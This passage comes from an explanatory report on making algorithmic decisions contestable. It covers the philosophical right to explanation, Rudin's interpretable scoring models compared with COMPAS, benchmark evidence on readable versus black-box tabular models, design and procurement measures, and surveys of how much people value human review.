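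Other questions are easier to answer about a model than about a loan officer. Anyone with access to a saved model can run a file again with only the applicant's race changed, which nobody can do with a person. A bank that allowed these tests could fairly say that its model was easier to examine than its staff. If it refuses, saying that humans are opaque too is a poor excuse, because the bank is blocking a check that could be done.

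### Speaking for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases that right on what it calls informed self-advocacy, which accuracy alone cannot provide. People need to be able to represent their interests to those who make decisions about them, plan their conduct to meet the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Vredenburgh's example is IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Even if such a model were right about 99 teachers in 100, the remaining teacher would not know what to dispute, and the others would not know how to improve.

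Vredenburgh sets three conditions for a right of this kind. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and do so without imposing too great a burden. She thinks self-advocacy is important enough when people deal with hierarchical institutions they cannot realistically avoid, including public and private bodies that have coercive power or control access to important goods. Her argument avoids the objection that it applies a double standard, because it applies equally to opaque bureaucracies that use no computers. In Kafka's *The Trial*, for example, Josef K. is arrested and executed without ever learning the charge.

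Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to explain their rules and the reasons that justify them, and free experts to explain what causes the results across the population. She does not ask for a trace of every output. A teacher could use these explanations to prepare for the next evaluation or to argue that a rule was unfair, but they would be less useful for challenging a false entry in her own record.

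*No right to an explanation*, a philosophy paper, rejects such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. The condition that explanations must work better than the alternatives seems the most open to challenge. A refused applicant who can see her data, add new facts and get a fresh decision from someone with authority might protect her interests without an explanation. But she would struggle to know which facts to add, and even a rough statement of the rules would help.

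### The cases that divide them

Nobody in this debate recommends using an untested model because it gives good explanations. Durán and Jongsma also don't think a reliable output is enough to decide what to do. In one of their examples, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and the algorithm's accuracy doesn't determine which of them is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues also discuss this difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021).

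The sides disagree more when someone has to justify a decision to a particular person. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient are supposed to make together. He discusses an opaque system that recommends a double mastectomy for a woman with cancer. She can know that the system is accurate and still not know why this would be better than a less drastic treatment.

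Durán and Jongsma suggest that the system list several suitable treatments, and that the system or the doctor add their risks and side effects. This could answer much of the objection. If the patient learned that the larger operation gave her a 96% chance of surviving five years and a smaller one gave her 94%, she could choose according to her own values without knowing how the software had calculated the figures. But if her figures were very different from those of most patients, she would want to know what about her made the difference, which she could not learn from the figures alone.

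Ibrahim and Hudson would require more explanation as the clinical risk rises. They accept an opaque model for predicting missed appointments, since its worst mistake might be an unnecessary reminder. For emergency triage, they want reasons that a clinician can understand and a way to investigate each case. British healthcare providers have a legal duty of candour to be open with patients after a serious safety incident. In the invented sepsis case, the hospital could tell the patient what happened but not why the software gave so little weight to her confusion.

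A defender of validation could reply that the hospital can truthfully tell her the tool misses a few patients in every hundred and she was one of them, but that gives her no information about her own case and does not protect the next patient on beta-blockers. The hospital could learn more by running her saved file again with a faster pulse, which requires access to the model but not the ability to trace its workings.

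Whether a decision needs an explanation depends on more than the risk involved. An alert for cardiac arrest concerns life and death, but a dispatcher has no time to study reasons, and the ambulance crew will soon find out whether the alert was right. The tool's track record is therefore a good basis for acting on the alert, provided the tool works for all kinds of callers. A refused loan rarely endangers anyone's life, but no later event will show that a refusal was mistaken, so the applicant needs some other way to test the decision.

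## Which designs make an output easier to challenge?

Before anyone complains, an organisation has largely determined how hard its outputs will be to challenge by choosing a model, setting a routine for its staff and deciding which records to keep. Each choice can be judged by what it lets a doctor, a loan officer or an applicant show that they could not have shown before.

### Disputing one line of a score

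The easiest output to check is one that a person can work out by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a five-line scoring model that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. The model is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow its steps from input to output. A machine-learning program called RiskSLIM chose the lines and the points for each.

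| Line | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher cut-off | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total gives the risk.

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These risks fit the formula behind traditional credit scores, with weights limited to whole numbers: log(p / (1 − p)) = total − 1. Each extra point multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 2.7.

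Suppose a 23-year-old has two arrests on file, one of them under a local ordinance. He gets three points and a risk of 88.1%. He then proves that the ordinance arrest belongs to his brother. That removes the point for the ordinance arrest and, because only one arrest is left, the point for having two or more. His total falls to 1 and his risk to 50.0%. He can work this out by hand and show it to a judge, without anyone's permission to run the model. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could check the answers that went into his COMPAS scores but could not have shown how much a corrected answer would change them.

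The young man can also object to a line itself, for example by asking why a 24-year-old gets a point that a 25-year-old does not. He can see what the score leaves out, too. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge with the five lines in front of her would know which facts she still had to weigh herself.

Even if the score is accurate, about 12 in 100 people with a total of 3 will not be arrested again, and a person with that total cannot use the five lines to show that he is one of them.

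A score with few inputs also gives staff fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% of forms with five entries.

Rudin traces the use of hand-made scores in criminal justice to 1928 and says that doctors have developed hundreds of them. This history shows that professionals can work with such scores, but not whether the scores help more patients or defendants get errors corrected.

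### Rudin's case for replacing black boxes

Rudin argues that organisations should not use a black box for high-stakes decisions and then add an explanation. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, the organisation could use the explanation instead. So a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one person in ten gets a false account, and nobody can tell which accounts are false without checking the model itself.

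An explanation can match a model's outputs and still name the wrong features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the formula could have picked up race even if COMPAS never used it. A defendant who relied on that formula in court might wrongly claim that COMPAS used race.

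For COMPAS, Rudin offers a replacement with three rules, produced by a program called CORELS. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. Rudin thinks companies keep selling complicated models partly because they couldn't charge much for three rules, and because defendants, rather than the companies, serve the extra years in prison when a score is wrong.

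She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Even that would give refused loan applicants a new argument, because they could show that the lender gained little or nothing by choosing a model they cannot read.

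### What readability costs on tables of data

How far such a rule would reach depends on how often a readable model can keep up. Much of the recent evidence concerns the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research. It learns a separate curve for each feature, reads one value off each curve for the person concerned, and adds them up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

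The two-feature terms cover pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. One such term could show the loan network's rule by adding nothing for a missed payment or a house move alone and a positive amount for both together. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) stresses that these contributions are exact for each prediction. An applicant who received them would have the lender's actual sum rather than a second program's estimate of it.

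On some tasks, a readable model scores almost as well as a black box. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine, which is a readable model, with several black boxes. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430. Two models that combine many decision trees scored 0.8439 and 0.8430, a neural network 0.8432, and a model called TabICL 0.8440. An earlier comparison, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, tested five readable models that add up curves against six common machine-learning models on twelve datasets and found the readable ones competitive.

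A much larger comparison looks worse for simple models. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report by the makers of one of the competing models, reproduces an October 2026 leaderboard of 41 methods on 142 datasets. Tabular foundation models take most of the top places. They are large networks, trained in advance, that read a table of past cases and predict the outcome of a new one. These are some of the results on the 44 datasets where the task was to predict a number.

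| Method | Share of comparisons won | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 87.0% | 3.5% |
| XGBoost, many decision trees (best version) | 50.0% | 10.3% |
| Linear model (best version) | 16.7% | 24.5% |

Across all 142 datasets, the best linear model won only 25.1% of its comparisons, so a bank that insists on a plain weighted sum may get much worse predictions. But the 41 methods include no explainable boosting machine, points score or rule list, so the leaderboard can't be used to judge how much worse those would predict. On the heart data, TabICL, a foundation model, beat the explainable boosting machine by only 0.001.

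Foundation models make old decisions harder to dispute. Each prediction depends on a table of past cases supplied to the model, so an organisation can reproduce it only if it has kept that table as well as the model and the person's file.

Rudin argues that leaderboards miss a benefit of readable models because nobody corrects the data between attempts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on fixed data. Reading the models let her team find faults in the data and false assumptions, and fixing those improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

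A lender still cannot know in advance which readable model to choose. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and methods that search for a short formula predicted numbers best. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, the methods had no stable ranking, so the lender would have to try several. Models built to be especially compact also took significantly longer to train. Billa and colleagues did not compare these methods with black boxes, but they consider an earlier study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

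Some researchers try to make neural networks themselves readable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a network that uses a dictionary of the kind applied to language models. It beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and did slightly worse than XGBoost on several. The network's inventors ran the comparison, which did not involve anyone trying to dispute an output.

### When a readable model is still hard to read

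A model described as interpretable can still be hard to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the shapes learned by explainable boosting machines can be so irregular, with sharp local jumps, that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. A loan officer might see the risk fall suddenly as the requested amount rises slightly, and not know whether the drop reflects a real pattern or noise. The officer could at least show that the drop exists, which would not be possible with a black box.

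Koike's remedy is to force each two-feature term into a simple hill shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard models that add up single-feature curves, and nearly as accurate as models that also include feature pairs. Accuracy depended on how many hills a person would have to inspect, so some trade-off between accuracy and ease of inspection remains.

Interpretable models are harder to design for images, because an X-ray has no ready-made features to put in a scorecard. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them. Still, she and her colleagues claim in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that researchers have built interpretable image networks without losing accuracy, even on the most challenging benchmarks.

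A network can be designed to point to parts of past images that resemble parts of the new one. A radiologist could then object that the two patches show different things, which she could not do with a bare score. But the network calculates the resemblance using learned numbers that have no names, so she could not find out why it rated the patches as alike. Even if the design lost no accuracy, she could check much less than the young man with his five lines. A hospital that wants software to read scans can realistically choose only between deep networks with more or less of this structure.

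### Changing what experts see, and when

Staff routines can make even an opaque recommendation easier to question. If an expert records her own judgment before seeing the output, there is evidence of whether the tool changed her mind. If a patient later complains about a diagnosis, the hospital can show whether the doctor had already reached it or switched to it after seeing the output.

Recording a judgment first offers clearly limited protection against bad advice. The pathologists and endoscopists had all given their own answers before seeing the AI's, and they still followed some bad advice and rejected some good advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice immediately, so neither can show how much the first judgment helped. Writing down a first judgment also takes time, and the breast radiologists at Urbanside had little to spare.

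Displaying a model's uncertainty gives the expert a reason to look again and the patient a reason to ask whether anyone did. Even a crude signal can be informative, such as whether the highlight in the endoscopy study held steady or flickered. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a chapter in a book edited by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, cites research in which people made better decisions when weather forecasts showed their uncertainty. But people can learn more easily from a weather forecast than from a diagnosis, because they find out the next day whether it rained. A model that relies on a shortcut can also give a wrong answer with high confidence.

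*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment in which admissions officers at a selective college saw one of two algorithmic scores that often disagreed about the same applicant. Which score they saw made little difference to who got in. The officers seemed to treat the score as one input among many when they read the whole file.

An arbitrary choice between models did not decide applicants' places, which is good news for them. But the result would have been the same if the officers had mostly ignored the scores, in which case the college gained little from using them. The experiment varied which score appeared, so it does not show what officers would do if the screen showed that two models disagreed.

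A system can also decline to answer when it is unsure and pass the case to an expert. This improves accuracy only when the expert does better than the model on the cases it declines. Suppose a model that is right in 95 of 100 cases passes the 20 it is least sure of to a doctor, and these include four of its five errors. The model gets 79 of the other 80 right. If the doctor gets 16 of her 20 right, the total is still 95. If those cases are hard for her too and she gets only 14 right, the total falls to 93.

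However, the 20 patients can ask the doctor for her reasons. Lenders already do something similar when they send applicants with middling scores to an employee, though they choose those applicants by estimated risk, not by how unsure the model is.

Finally, an explanation is easier to challenge if it cites a fact that people can check outside the model. If a letter gives the reason as "no payment received in March" instead of "payment history", an applicant can check it against her bank statement, even if the rest of the letter misdescribes the model.

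*Shaping Our Tools* describes a more ambitious approach from researchers who built software to assess and train psychotherapists. They recommend letting users break an overall rating into its parts, trace each prediction back to its source, and record their disagreement in the system. A therapist could then point to the part of a session the software misjudged. The chapter also recommends that professionals set visible alert thresholds themselves, so that a doctor could see when a patient's score was just short of an alert. It calls contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques to deploy".

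### Writing the right to challenge into the contract

Many of these options are no longer available once an organisation has signed a contract that omits them. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) therefore advises American government bodies to plan for challenges before they decide to automate. Its advice came from a workshop of officials, technology companies, academics and advocates, which *Challenging the Machine* (2024) describes in full.

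The proposals on government contracts address the problem in Houston, where SAS kept its formula secret even from the school district. A contract would require the supplier to deliver a system whose decisions people can contest, and the supplier could not use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. Under such a contract, the district could have checked a teacher's score or hired someone to do it.

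Landau and colleagues also want agencies to be able to reproduce any decision, which means keeping the version of the model and its fitted numbers. Someone whose file contained a false entry could then have the corrected file run through the system that decided the case. They propose a different protection for someone with a relevant fact that the model never received. If the law makes "medical necessity" the standard, a patient must be able to present any evidence of it to the reviewer, whether or not the software has an input for it.

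Before launch, agencies would test the appeal process on real cases, with the kinds of people who will have to use it. This seems especially useful because an agency could plant a known error in a test file and see whether an ordinary claimant can get it corrected. Participants should not end up worse off than under the old system. Agencies would also keep an "off-ramp", a way to stop using the software if people prove unable to challenge it.

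The advice to treat many challenges as a warning sign is sound, but a low number doesn't show that the decisions are correct, because most people may never appeal, as the families in the nH Predict lawsuit allege. An agency would learn more by reviewing a random sample of uncontested decisions.

These proposals are untested. Landau and colleagues based them on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Parts of them are already practical, since hospitals have run an old sepsis model alongside its replacement, though they didn't do this to help patients with complaints.

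### The review that people say they want

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked each of 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times. The researchers varied six features at random to estimate how much each one changed the chance that a person would pick a system.

| Feature | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
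|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | +28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent check for bias | +6.8 |

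People valued having a human make the decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. An option in which a human decides only among those who pass the AI's screening was nearly as popular, even though it does nothing for the people the AI has already rejected.

Participants valued an appeal about as much at the lowest error rate as at the highest, even though it could help 100 of 1,000 qualified applicants at the lowest and 300 at the highest. Wang and colleagues think applicants may partly value procedures for their own sake, not only for correcting mistakes. Participants also did not learn how well the appeal worked, and some may not have combined the two figures.

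Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people may want a human reviewer because they expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. In earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it.

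Other studies asked what people would need to use a review. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* reports on 21 interviews about a system that detects illegal holiday rentals. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) concludes from this work that people rarely contest a decision alone. They rely on officials who can tell them what happened and on third parties who can help, so a web form with a comment box would leave out much of what they need. In a separate online experiment, Yurrita Semperena found that explanations and appeals made a process seem fairer.

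An appeal can make a system seem fairer without correcting any errors. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study preferred systems with an appeal, but they didn't know whether appeals ever changed a result, so an employer could please applicants with an appeal that never did. Reviewers need the power to reverse a rejection, and if employers published how often reviewers did so, applicants could tell whether appeals change results.
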